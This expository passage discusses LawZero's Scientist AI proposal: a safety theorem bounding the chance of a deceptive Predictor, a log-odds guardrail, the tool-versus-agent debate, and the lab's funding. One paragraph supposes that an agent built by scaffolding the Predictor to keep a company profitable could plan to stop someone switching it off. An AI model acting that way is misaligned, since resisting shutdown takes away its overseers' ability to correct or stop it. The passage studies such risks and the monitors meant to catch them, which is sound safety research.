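R is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of loss, before training favours some networks over others. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion instead, the upper limit is 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

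The theorem is sound, but it doesn't show that either number is small. Bengio and colleagues rely on informal arguments for that, and CoinRun gives some reason to doubt the one about C. Training in CoinRun was much more likely to produce an agent that moved right than one that went to the coin, although both behaviors scored equally well on the training objective. But moving right is a simple habit, and deceiving people consistently across thousands of questions is much more complicated, so it would be surprising if training produced that as easily.

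The Explainer provides another check because it must give reasons in ordinary language. If the Predictor rates a plan as safe, the stated reasons should support that conclusion, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could have beliefs that never appear in words, and they don't claim to have solved this problem, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

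The argument also does not cover mistakes that come from limits in the data. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is poisonous, a perfect Predictor will predict that it is safe. The theorem measures danger by the probabilities that follow from the data, not by what is true.

### The guardrail

The design includes a guardrail for dangerous answers. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if it does so and if it says nothing. It compares the two using log-odds:

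log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

If releasing an answer would raise the risk from 1 to 2 per cent, the log-odds rise by about 0.70. The system withholds the answer if its threshold is 0.5 but releases it if the threshold is 1.

People have to choose both the threshold and the list of harms. The formula also contains a less obvious value judgment. An increase from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 raises the log-odds by 0.69, almost as much as an increase from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, although it adds only a hundredth as much risk. A designer who cared about the expected number of deaths would treat the two cases very differently.

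By Minsky's standard, the complete system has a represented goal, unlike the Predictor on its own. The guardrail specifies outcomes to avoid and guides what the system does by predicting the effects of each answer. This goal is limited, and people wrote it down and can change it. The system can always say nothing, and the goal gives it no reason to prevent harms that its answers would not cause.

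### Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone can also use a predictor to pursue almost any goal by asking which action would probably achieve it, as with the hospital robot's Bayesian network. A short program could repeatedly query the Predictor, carry out the action it identifies and feed back the result. The combined system would then have a goal, even though the Predictor still would not.

Omohundro's argument could then apply to the combination. Suppose the program asks the Predictor for the plan most likely to keep a company profitable for ten years. If someone might switch the program off before then, an accurate answer could include stopping them. The Predictor would give this answer, like any other, because the data support it, so its lack of goals would not protect that person.

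Honesty does provide a way to check the plan. The guardrail or a cautious user could query the Predictor about the plan's side effects and get an equally honest answer. This would help only if the user wanted to know and had not removed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees cover neither deliberate misuse nor the safety of agents built around the Predictor. LawZero is now researching such agents, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

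### Tools against agents

Even if a predictor is safe, people may prefer to build agents. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, started a well-known debate about this in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, he argued that an advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a good route but doesn't drive the car, so the user can ignore the route.

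The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. They would be cheaper and faster, because a tool has to wait for a person to approve each step, which is far too slow for a business such as automated share trading. They would also become more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own experiments, data and calculations learns more than one that can't.

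The second argument is more serious for Scientist AI, because consequence invariance means the Predictor can't learn through trial and error during a training run. But a system can choose useful experiments without rewarding the Predictor for their results. A scaffold could use the Predictor's probabilities to calculate the value of information, as Pathfinder did, and developers could add the results to the next training set. This would probably be slower than letting an agent learn continuously, and nobody has shown how much less capable the system would be.

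Events have favoured Gwern on the economic argument. Tarsney expects people to build more agents because systems that carry out plans by themselves can replace human labour. In Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio calls it a false choice to think that we need agents to get the benefits of AI, and argues that a cure for cancer would not be worth a serious risk of killing billions of people. But Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that he acknowledges most leading laboratories are still pursuing agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs.

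LawZero's main answer is that Scientist AI doesn't have to replace agents. A company could use it as a guardrail that checks what an agent is about to do and blocks anything too dangerous. The company would keep most of the agent's speed and pay only for the checks. However, Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Someone would therefore have to train a predictor on the same scale as the best agents, and do it again as they improved.

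### What LawZero has built

LawZero began in June 2025 with about $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on a small scale and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a larger version. The Gates Foundation made a grant that August for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms, as LawZero (2025) announced. In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating "core components" of Scientist AI at scale.

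The most substantial publication so far is the paper with the safety theorem, also from July 2026. The system it describes is still largely a plan. For example, the paper sets out what rewriting the training data has to achieve but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. This step is crucial because a program that recorded people's claims as facts would bring back the problem that the rewriting was meant to remove.

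The design also requires training the Predictor from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people. As a cheaper experiment in the meantime, Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further with the Scientist AI objective on rewritten data, to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. A good result would be encouraging, but a bad one would be harder to interpret because the fault might lie in the new method or in what the model had already learned from people.
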